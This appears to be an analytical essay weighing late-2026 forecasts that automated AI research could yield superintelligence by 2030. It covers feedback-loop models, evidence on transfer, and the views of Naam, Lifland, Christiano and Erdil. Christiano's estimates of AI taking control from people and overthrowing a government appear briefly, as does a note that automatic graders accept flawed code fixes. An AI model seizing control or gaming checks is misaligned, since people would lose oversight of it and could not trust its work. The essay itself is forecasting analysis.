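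Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and thinks most models neglect it. In the equation above, every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Ord shows that if each trip takes a fixed time, growth can be very fast but can never reach infinity on a particular date, however large the improvement at each step. For growth to reach infinity, the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. He thinks a period of accelerating growth would probably end when companies could no longer shorten the generation time.

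Patel's forecast requires one year of very fast progress, not infinite growth. But even one such year would be difficult if new models arrived on a fixed schedule. With a new model every three months, the 22 doublings would have to fit into four generations, so each model would have to be about 45 times as efficient as the last. The transformer brought a sixfold efficiency gain in German translation, so each quarter would need slightly more than two inventions of that size. With a new model every month, each would have to be 3.6 times as efficient as the last, which is easier to imagine.

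A company can shorten the cycle in several ways. It can give its agents a partly trained model and swap in newer versions as training continues, as OpenAI did during its work on the Navier–Stokes problem. It can improve the agents' tools and instructions without retraining the model. It can also use more efficient training methods to finish the same run sooner, though it then has to choose between a faster run and a better model. Slow training is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI would go from expert researcher to superintelligence in days. It is a weaker reason to doubt six years' progress in one, unless each generation needs a full-sized run lasting several months.

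### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist known for predicting the fall in the price of solar power, thinks the feedback is far too weak for even fully autonomous research to cause runaway acceleration. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, published on Noah Smith's blog on 27 September, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But he estimates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

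He argues that AI has improved steadily only because companies kept putting in exponentially more money, chips and people. Ideas get harder to find, so better AI may be necessary just to keep up the present pace. A company's AI could then do more and more of the work while its models improved no faster than before. Naam also said in September that there was no sign of acceleration.

To illustrate his estimate, suppose AI becomes 1% better and is then used to do research. If the feedback loop has a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, that research makes AI another 0.1% to 0.2% better, which in turn adds 0.01% to 0.04%, and so on. The total improvement is between 1.11% and 1.25%. The feedback adds usefully to the progress that people and chips produce, but then dies away.

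The best theoretical reply is that a research loop with people in it may reveal little about one without them. Suppose AI does 90% of a researcher's work instantly and a person still has to do the remaining 10%. The work goes ten times faster, and further improvement in AI's 90% can't speed it up any more. If AI then learns to do the last 10% as well, that limit disappears. A loop measured before that point could therefore look weak until just before it became strong. This reply doesn't address the shortage of chips or the exhaustion of easy ideas, and Naam's case depends on both.

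The best empirical reply came from METR six weeks later. Davidson divides the loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply about each:

1. Better models supply more research labour. Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed, because AI's contribution grew a great deal while the models made only about two years' worth of progress.
2. More labour produces more research effort, to the extent that chips allow. Here he changed his mind only slightly.
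3. More research effort produces better models. He thinks this stage is a bit stronger than he had believed, since some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress simply becoming easier.

He adds that someone who doubts AI's role in the speed-up should raise their estimate of the third stage more. If progress is faster, at least one stage must be stronger than expected, unless companies began adding staff or chips for experiments much faster than before. But nostalgebraist's explanation is still possible: large-scale reinforcement learning may have given progress a one-time boost, which would not keep the loop accelerating. Davidson concludes that the evidence points towards accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

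Google's steady index supports Naam, who gave further evidence in his November article. Forecasters often use a model's benchmark scores to estimate its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. Naam compared these estimates with the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside the companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as the observed length at OpenAI and 41 times as long as that at Google. The observed length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Benchmark-based forecasts of when AI could take over a researcher's whole job may therefore start from a time horizon that is far too long.

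None of this refutes METR, which measured how fast models improve, not how long a task they can finish at work. But it does suggest that full automation is further away than Patel's "couple of months", and the compressed year can't begin until research is fully automated. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. Smith, who introduces the article, is agnostic about the explosion. He doubts that it matters much in practice because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way, but it does matter for a forecast with a 2030 deadline.

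In March, Lambert (2026) had taken a position close to Naam's in *Lossy self-improvement*, expecting a year or more of rapid progress but no fast takeoff.

### Superintelligence within a year?

At the other extreme, Cotra wrote the day after METR's report that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A company could make six years' progress in one if the pace at which it improves its models kept doubling. If it starts at twice the old pace, and the pace doubles again after each year's worth of progress by the old standard, the first year's worth takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks, and so on. Six years' worth takes just under 12 months.

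The result depends heavily on how much progress it takes to double the pace. By Davidson's account, the models made about two years' worth of progress between October 2025 and October 2026, while the pace roughly doubled. If every further doubling also takes two years' worth, six years' worth takes 21 months, with 12 months for the first two years' worth, six for the next two and three for the last two. If the pace instead stays at double, six years' worth takes three years.

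| What happens to the pace after it reaches double | Time for six years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| It doubles again with every year's worth of progress | 12 months |
| It doubles again with every two years' worth | 21 months |
| It stays at double | 3 years |

At the pace in the bottom row, another six years' worth of progress would take three years, from November 2026 to November 2029, so it would arrive before 2030 even if the pace never rose again. Patel could therefore be wrong that six years' progress will fit into one and still be right about the date, provided that METR's doubling is real and lasting and that another step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-6 is enough for superintelligence.

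The weak point in Cotra's extrapolation is the assumption that acceleration compounds, which she states openly. One doubling, measured with wide error bars, cannot show that another will follow. She also points out that AI has to help more and more just to hold a new pace, which is a reason to expect further acceleration to be harder. But she thinks it reasonable to expect the help to grow, because the models are still getting better.

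Davidson also has a toy model, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes among several forecasting methods. The model predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a software-only singularity, meaning that better software keeps speeding up the production of better software without faster growth in chips. In the standard model, this condition means that r is above 1 and chips impose no early ceiling. The toy model can help estimate how long an explosion would take, but it can't be evidence that one will happen, because it assumes one.

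Davidson does not assume this condition himself. He says compute bottlenecks are still very plausible and an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable", and he describes himself as less bullish than Lifland and his colleagues seem to be. Someone who gives the condition a 50% chance should expect automation to lead to the toy model's fast year only about half the time.

These models all treat progress as one quantity, so they can't represent Cindy Wu's objection that raising a measure is easier than choosing the right one. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts Lifland and colleagues' model to include this objection. In the adapted model, AI has to judge which small experiments will produce gains that survive in a large training run, and whether a higher score will mean anything in real use. Companies can check the first kind of judgement quite easily, but the second only slowly and with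 difficulty, so in the model AI improves at the second one sixth as fast as at the first.

This change moves the model's date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is close to Patel's superintelligence, from June 2027 to February 2029. ronbodkin chose the factor of six as a plausible baseline rather than measuring it, so the 20-month delay is more an illustration than a forecast. February 2029 is still within Patel's deadline, but learning what works in the real world more slowly would push the date past 2030.

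## Would better AI research make AI better at everything else?

Patel's second forecast requires six years of compressed progress to reach every field, but a reader named Jim, who writes as The 1690 Project, saw no sign of that. In a comment on the essay, he asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day. Jim had such a job, and wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all".

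Patel replied that he uses AI daily, but agreed that today's models are narrow and that GPT-6 still can't replace his video editor.

But Patel argued that GPT-3 was narrow too, and that GPT-6 does "basically everything way better". He expects another improvement of that size to produce systems as generally capable as people and "on track to then rapidly become better than humans at everything". Jim's experience does not refute this forecast, because Patel describes the present much as Jim does.

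The comparison with GPT-3 shows that progress was broad but doesn't explain why. In those years companies invented better methods, but they also gathered more text, paid people to rate answers, and bought practice environments for one kind of work after another. Automated researchers might produce six years' worth of new methods in a year, but people would still produce only one year's worth of ratings and records of their work. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how piecemeal this work has become. At Mechanize, which builds practice environments, one engineer spends a week on each, to fix a single failure noticed in a leading model. AIs could build these environments much faster, but only if they knew what a good result looked like in each job.

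### Methods that spread and skills that spread

Patel's two historical examples support different claims. One is the transformer, whose design developers reused for new tasks. A transformer trained to translate could not draw or write essays, so developers trained new ones on the enormous quantities of web pages and images that people had already put online. This is good evidence that a method invented for one purpose can work for others when there is data to train on.

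Training reasoning models on mathematics and programming also made them better at other work. Patel once expected a great deal from this kind of transfer. In 2023 he asked Grant Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI, and Sanderson thought it would be one more benchmark. When they spoke again on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Patel said Sanderson had been right.

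His November argument relies on the fact that AI research produces better AI, while mathematics produces theorems. If an AI doing that research discovers just one way of learning that works in any field, its skill at mathematics, or even at AI research, doesn't have to transfer to other fields by itself.

### How far practice on checkable tasks carries over

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured transfer in small open models, mainly one with four billion parameters. They trained copies of it on 5,000 questions each, changing only the questions and the scoring. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer against the known one. Conversation has no single correct answer, so they used a reward model, a second AI model trained on people's preferences to predict which replies they would like.

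| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with answers checked | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Practice at mathematics helped a lot with programming, although the practice questions included almost no programming. It also raised the conversation scores, which are the percentage of replies that an AI judge preferred to another model's. That gain was 45% as large as the gain from direct practice on one test and 71% as large on the other.

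More training on questions with checkable answers did not close the gap. General-Reasoner, built on the same base model, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects but scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. A likely reason, given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that checkable rewards "usually capture only a narrow notion of quality". Ilya Sutskever suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that reinforcement learning may make models "a little too single-minded", though he called this the more whimsical of his two explanations for their odd mistakes.

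These results may not hold for the largest models. The untrained model was very bad at conversation, so part of its improvement may have come from just learning to give orderly answers, which leading models already do. A chat reply is also a much smaller piece of work than an edited interview.

Transfer in the other direction is more encouraging for Patel, because practice at conversation, which has no known answers, improved the model's mathematics almost as much as practice at mathematics did. A company with a good judge may therefore not need a task to be strictly verifiable. Patel told Sanderson that DeepSeek had trained a model to check proofs written in ordinary language, using another model to assess the checker's feedback. He also suspected that coding agents had begun to write cleaner code because of AI judges.

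But somebody has to supply the judge's standards. Yin and colleagues' reward model was trained on a large collection of human preferences. *RLPR* (2025) describes a way to train a model without a checker, by rewarding it according to the probability it assigns to a reference answer, but this still requires a reference answer. Sanderson thought models could tell a B essay from an A essay, but not an A essay from one that people would want to read. A company that used such a judge for training would get more A essays, but not necessarily more that people would want to read.

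### Coffee mugs and neon signs

Vision has lagged behind mathematics even on tasks that a child could do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly in a single attempt. The questions come in groups of four close variants. When models had to be right consistently across variants and repeated attempts, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The best of them scored 92.4%. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

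Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text, so reasoning, which Patel gives as an example of a method that spread, has done so unevenly. Other tests also point to perception as the weak point. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. In the spatial puzzles of *StateSight* (2026), the models' most common error was misreading the picture, followed by faulty reasoning.

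Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so their exam is not a fair sample of easy tasks. Vision is also unlikely to be a lasting barrier. Software can draw any number of scenes with a known count of steaming mugs, so counting them is a verifiable task, and by Patel's rule the models should soon be very good at it.

Inconsistency matters more for whole jobs. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time. It can do better if it notices and corrects its errors, but that is harder when nobody has defined what counts as an error.

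### Work that nobody can replay

Patel told Sanderson that being able to check a task is not enough, because "it has to be grindable" as well. A developer can copy a software project a hundred times, have agents try to add the same feature to every copy, and reinforce whatever the successful ones did differently. Nobody can copy a day on the stock market or the launch of a business, so each attempt starts from different circumstances, and it is hard to tell whether those or the agent's choices caused a success. Even practising Amazon's checkout thousands of times is difficult, because websites try to block bots.

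Some jobs also have goals that are hard to state and results that take a long time to appear. Patel described how Andy Matuschak and a collaborator tried to get models to write good flashcards, using elaborate prompts and reinforcement learning, without much success. A good card has to bring the right idea to mind three months later, so its writer has to imagine what the reader will be thinking by then. A developer also has to wait three months to test the card properly. The wait can be much longer for a new mathematical concept, and Patel put it at perhaps a century for group theory.

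Experiments in medicine can take months or years. If a drug trial lasts 18 months, researchers can complete only two in three years, one after the other, however quickly they think. Slow trials limit discoveries more than they limit expertise, since the best human experts have to wait for them too. AI could match those experts without curing Alzheimer's disease by 2030, but it would need the judgement they acquired over years of cases.

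AI is further behind at physical work. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind predicts that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If "every field" includes surgery and plumbing, robots would have to progress from folding laundry to matching the best surgeons and plumbers in about three years. Patel's forecast is easier to defend if it covers only cognitive work, as the definition of TED-AI does.

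### Data that a laboratory cannot compute

Reed argues that AI companies lack the data for AI to practise most jobs. A more efficient way of learning would not fix this, he argues, because it would still need some examples, though fewer. Programmers leave behind the code itself, but most other work leaves only descriptions and advice. As he puts it, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of start-up fundraising). He compares training on descriptions and advice to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

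Simulation can supply them when somebody knows the rules. A computer can play millions of games of chess against itself because the rules determine who has won. A simulated customer, by contrast, has only the tastes that its designer gave it. Reed borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that people reveal what they want by choosing. Nobody knows how they will respond to a new product until somebody offers it to them, and more chips cannot compute the answer.

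In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Sutton and his former student Javed make the broader claim that an agent has to keep updating what it has learned because the world is far more complex than any simulator.

Automatic checks can mislead even in programming. On SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept, according to a finding Reed cites. An isolated group of AI researchers could spend a year raising such scores without knowing how much of the improvement was real.

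Real companies, however, can watch their agents work for their own staff, as OpenAI does, and learn from customers who agree to share data. Reed's argument therefore counts mainly against a leap to superintelligence inside a closed data centre. It is weaker against rapid progress by a company whose models thousands of businesses already use, though the company would still have to wait for those businesses to produce results.

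### Does automated research solve continual learning, or assume it?

In 2025 Patel's main objection to early forecasts was that models don't get better at a job by doing it. In his reply to Jim, he assumes that automated researchers will remove this obstacle during the compressed year. Daniel Kokotajlo likewise told Patel in November that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would "melt away" once AI had automated AI research and progress had sped up.

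The assumption is reasonable for the parts of the problem that researchers can measure in a laboratory. One of these is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable". Researchers can test for it by teaching a model several tasks in sequence and then rechecking the first. They can also compare two learning methods with a test Patel proposes, which times how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game.

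Learning from rare and vague feedback is harder to test. A game keeps score and can be restarted within seconds, whereas a video editor may get a few comments a week and audience figures that depend partly on the guest. Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell which of two continual-learning methods was better without testing both on a varied set of real problems. If each trial ran both methods in real jobs for three months, only four consecutive trials would fit into Patel's compressed year.

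An AI that can learn on the job still needs experience to learn from. Copies could pool their experience, so a thousand of them working for a month would gather about 83 years of it. That would make up for a lack of practice, but it wouldn't speed up feedback that takes a year to arrive.

Patel's dates could leave little time for AI to become expert in slow fields. If automated researchers arrive in late 2028 and need a year to discover a good method, AI would have only weeks to do this before 2030. If they arrive in early 2027, it would have almost two years. His forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is therefore much more plausible if automated researchers arrive at the early end of his range.

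### Doing a job and changing an economy

Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, treats superintelligence, a transformed economy and automated AI research as three separate claims, although the first two are often forecast together. He notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. AI could match the best accountants in 2029 while most firms still employed accountants, because they would first have to trust it, give it access to their records and settle who pays for its mistakes. A workplace might therefore look much the same on the day Patel's forecast came true.

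But if Reed is right about data, slow adoption would also delay superintelligence, because AI would have to work in a field before it could become expert in it. That process resembles the "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" that Patel described on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in June 2025. His new forecast requires AI companies to get most of the way to superintelligence in their own laboratories first.

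## How the forecast compares with others made that month

Patel's essay appeared amid several similar forecasts. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published theirs on 10 November, three days before his. On 16 November Patel interviewed Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI do what people intend (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. Two days later Mowshowitz added his own estimates to his survey of other people's. On 27 November Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who thinks a sudden explosion is much less likely.

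| Forecaster | Event | When | Probability | Condition | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, 13 November | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | None given | None stated | Automated research will fit years of progress into one |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | In 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown | METR's findings at Anthropic |
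| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Before 2028 | 35–65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown | METR's findings at Anthropic |
| Christiano, 16 November | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | Within a year | About 1 in 3 | No slowdown | AI is taking over more and more of AI development |
| Mowshowitz, 18 November | SAR | In 2027 | Under 50%, but not far under | No collective slowdown | What the companies had already said about their pace |
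| Kokotajlo, 27 November | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | Above 50% | No substantial slowdown | AI research is close to full automation |
| Erdil, 27 November | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% | None stated | Too little evidence that AI can keep improving itself without more chips |
| Erdil, 27 November | Full automation | 2040 | 50% | None stated | The same |

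### Disagreements about words and about the world

Some of these forecasters are predicting different things. Christiano means AI "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Patel's superintelligence only has to match the best people in each field. An AI that meets Christiano's standard should also meet Patel's, so Christiano should give Patel's event at least a one in three chance over the same year. The 35–65% for TED-AI is for an easier event than Christiano's and a period about six weeks longer, so the two forecasts may be consistent at the lower end of that range.

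Christiano also put the risk that AI takes control from people next year at about 10%, which is easy to confuse with his estimate of the chance that somebody builds superintelligence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The 10% seems to allow for developers slowing down, because he said the risk would be significantly higher if they went ahead at full speed.

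The forecasters can be compared by how likely they consider TED-AI by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down. Lifland and colleagues say 35–65%. Christiano's views imply about a third or more. Mowshowitz's views imply less than 50%, because an AI that beats experts at virtually everything can also do AI research, so TED-AI can't come before SAR. Erdil's forecast implies at most 20%, since that is his figure for the end of 2028. Patel says only that it is plausible.

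The remaining gap between 20% and 65% is a real disagreement, since the odds differ more than sevenfold, from one to four to nearly two to one. Mowshowitz also disagrees with Lifland and colleagues, but only slightly, and they are forecasting the same event, SAR in 2027. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

Patel's forecast is not the most extreme in this group. If "I now expect" means a chance above 50%, he gives superintelligence by 2030 roughly the odds that Kokotajlo gives it by 2029. Erdil's forecast is much further from Patel's. If Erdil's full automation is close enough to superintelligence to compare, and his probability rises evenly from 20% in 2029 to 50% in 2040, he would give superintelligence about a 23% chance by 2030.

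Some of the forecasters are trying to prevent what they predict, so the conditions on their forecasts matter too. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he told Patel would take at least several months. If companies do slow down, nobody will be able to score these conditional forecasts. Patel states no condition, so a long enough pause would make his forecast wrong even if his argument about automated research were right.

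### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of SAR in six ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
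| Extend the growing speed-up that each point of model capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, which assumes a self-sustaining loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the simulations that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The first three are conservative in that they leave out any further acceleration from AI doing more of the research. The second may also be too optimistic in one respect, because staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

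The last and most elaborate method uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about how hard research is to automate and how much automation helps. Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which, by November 2026, AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, the figure they calculated from METR's report. The median arrival date for SAR in those futures is February 2027.

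They then added a second requirement, that by May AI had raised the pace to only 1.2 times what it would have been without AI, and the date moved later. In the futures that met both requirements, AI's extra contribution grows 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. The futures that met only the first requirement typically had even faster growth, so they reached SAR sooner.

Very few of the simulations could have passed this filter. In August, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. Lifland and colleagues say this prominently and conclude that something was wrong with the model. They test several explanations without reaching a firm answer.

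METR's number could also be wrong. A 4% chance means odds of 1 to 24, so somebody who fully trusted the August model would reach even odds only if METR's report were 24 times likelier with a real speed-up than without one. METR's estimate is probably not strong enough evidence for that, since an overall speed-up of only 1.3 would not have surprised METR's own team. The new forecast is therefore reasonable only for someone who already doubted the old model or had other evidence. Lifland and colleagues had some of both, and they say that many other factors influenced them, although METR's report was the largest.

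On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast an easier milestone than SAR, the Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. By November all three thought that SAR, which has to replace researchers as well as programmers, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's forecast had moved earlier by at least two years in under three months. Kokotajlo shared the new forecast on X and wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), which gives his words in Chinese.

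### What Erdil sees differently

Erdil told Patel that he disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about a software-only singularity. That would require the loop to continue "for many orders of magnitude" with the same chips and roughly the same real-world data. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence that it would.

Erdil's doubt concerns what happens after AI research is automated, and METR's findings are less directly relevant to that than to when automation will come. They made Davidson expect full automation much sooner, but made him only moderately more inclined to think that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence. When Davidson revised his post on 18 November, he added that many people had missed the second lesson. Erdil could accept all of METR's report, and even Patel's forecast about AI researchers, and still reject Patel's forecast about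 every field.

He expects AI to keep improving, and to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop for computer games, by next year. If it could do so without practising each game for a very long time, it would pass a test similar to the one Patel proposed for measuring how fast models learn.

Erdil put the chance at "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years, which runs to November 2029. Patel's summary rounds this to about 20% and ends the period before 2029, nearly a year earlier. Erdil was also describing a larger explosion than Patel's forecast needs. His example was ten years' progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace, while Patel expects about six years' progress in one year. Erdil offered the example loosely, but he might give Patel's milder version a higher probability than his own.

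His later date fits the same view. He puts up to 20 percentage points of probability on the next two years or so, but only about 30 on the following 11. If a software explosion doesn't happen soon, he thinks progress will depend on more chips, more data and better robots, which he expects to take a long time. Patel also put more probability per year on the near term in 2025, when he thought progress would become harder after 2030.

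Kokotajlo puts the chance of automating AI research in 2027 at slightly better than even, and thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He and Erdil agreed that their probabilities were not very different, and that people need a workable plan in either case. A move from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four, so a single strong piece of evidence could bring their estimates together. They still disagree about what to do now, because Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

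### How independent are the forecasts?

Five forecasters who reach similar conclusions are much more convincing if they used different evidence than if they all read the same report. If the chance of superintelligence by some date starts at 20% and each forecaster has separate evidence that doubles the odds, combining all the evidence raises the chance to 89%. If all five forecasters rely on the same piece of evidence, the chance rises only to 33%.

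The November forecasts are closer to the second case. METR's report was the largest influence on Lifland and colleagues, and it is the first evidence Patel's essay presents. Christiano also cited it, according to Constantin. The report's most informative evidence is redacted, so none of them could have checked its central estimate from the public version.

The forecasters also influence one another. Thomas Larsen, who worked with Patel on the essay, is also an author of the AI Futures update, which uses Davidson's toy model. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already begun to shorten his forecast when Christiano's interview came out, and he says in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that the interview pushed him further in that direction. Treating the forecasts of Patel, Christiano and Häggström as independent would count METR's report more than once.

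Agreement among the six AI Futures methods has the same weakness, because several start from data about Anthropic and one assumes the loop whose strength is in dispute. In August the team had forecast the Automated Coder with three methods and called their similar answers "a somewhat encouraging sign" that the forecasts were robust. Less than three months later, METR's estimate was far from what the model had predicted.

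Christiano also cited the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month. This evidence doesn't depend on METR, but it shows what AI can do in mathematics rather than how much it speeds up its own development. METR also found faster progress in later tests of public models, but couldn't determine the cause from them.

Mowshowitz argues that METR's report should not have changed so many minds, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace. He tells people who changed their views late that they "should have made a lot of these updates months ago". If he is right, the cluster of forecasts in November reflects when people accepted the evidence more than when it appeared. His complaint is only partly fair, because the companies had an interest in what they said about themselves, and METR was the first outside group to examine the internal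 records and attribute most of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting, and his own estimate for 2027 is lower than that of the team he criticizes for updating late.

### The forecasters' records

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed record, because its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these with what happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

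That average covers very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to only 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted for that time. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the result depends on which prediction is used. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that the team's model should have produced, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team published, which contained an error.

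In February, using their team's own estimates, Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. The new forecast depends on this speedup. By November, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of the scenario, using METR's estimate. The shift over those nine months probably reflects both a real acceleration and a change in how people estimate the speedup.

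The team has revised its forecast for the full automation of coding before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a new model in December 2025 that put this milestone three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team expected less of a speed-up before that point. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models could complete longer tasks than expected. Four months later, his median was November 2027. Willingness to revise in both directions is a good quality in a forecaster, but it also means the latest date may soon change again.

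If the team is again overestimating the pace of progress, and actual progress is 75% as fast as predicted, an event it expects at the end of 2027 would happen around May 2028. Automated researchers would still arrive within Patel's "couple of years".

Forecasters outside this circle have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said six months, six to 18 would have been a good guess. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, is 16 months after Patel's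 essay. Extending Todd's rule to that longer period gives a date between March 2028 and November 2030, so automated AI research could arrive after Patel's deadline for superintelligence.

Christiano told Patel that he was generally happy with many of his past predictions about AI. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) comments that even people who expected fast progress, himself included, expected too little. Patel's bets from 2025 won't be settled until 2028 and 2032.

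Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions held up well. Kokotajlo predicted that chatbots would be followed by models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then by agents. His predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. That record is a reason to take Kokotajlo seriously about what AI will be able to do, but his forecast also depends on whether companies and governments decide to slow down, and he has been worse at predicting that kind of thing.

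## How the essay was received while people argued over an AI bubble

Patel published his essay on Friday 13 November, at the end of a week in which the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia resigned and technology shares fell sharply. Readers and newsletter writers responded within days, but no major news outlet seems to have covered the essay in the next three weeks.

### Who took it up

Salvaggio published his critique on 17 November in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine about technology and democracy. The next day Mowshowitz gave the essay its own section in his survey of revised forecasts. Noah Smith quoted the essay on 20 November in his economics newsletter, Noahpinion. On 24 November Patel replied to objections, including Jim's comment under the essay and Cindy Wu's post on X. He chose which objections to answer, so they may not be typical of readers' views.

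Other pieces covered the same subject without discussing the essay, and two of them predate it. In *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, published in TIME on 7 August, Booth (2026) asked whether to believe AI developers who fear that progress will soon accelerate violently. In September, Naam argued against an intelligence explosion.

The Associated Press reported METR's finding, Patel's main piece of evidence, a week after he did, without mentioning him. In *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Huamani (2026) presented the finding as a safety concern. She wrote that it underscored the concerns of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

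Nearly everyone who responded to Patel writes about AI regularly. His second forecast covers every field, but few people from fields outside AI have publicly examined it.

### A record share sale in a falling market

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company raised about $81 billion from the public and was raising another $26 billion privately from buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. The public sale was the largest initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, on record.

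Two days earlier, Salvaggio had put Anthropic's target valuation at $1.4 trillion, which matches the top of the company's original price range. The opening and closing figures below come from ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The first two valuations are calculated from the same number of shares.

| Stage | Price per share | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Original range | $70–78 | about $1.3–1.4 trillion |
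| Sale price, 18 November | $83 | about $1.5 trillion |
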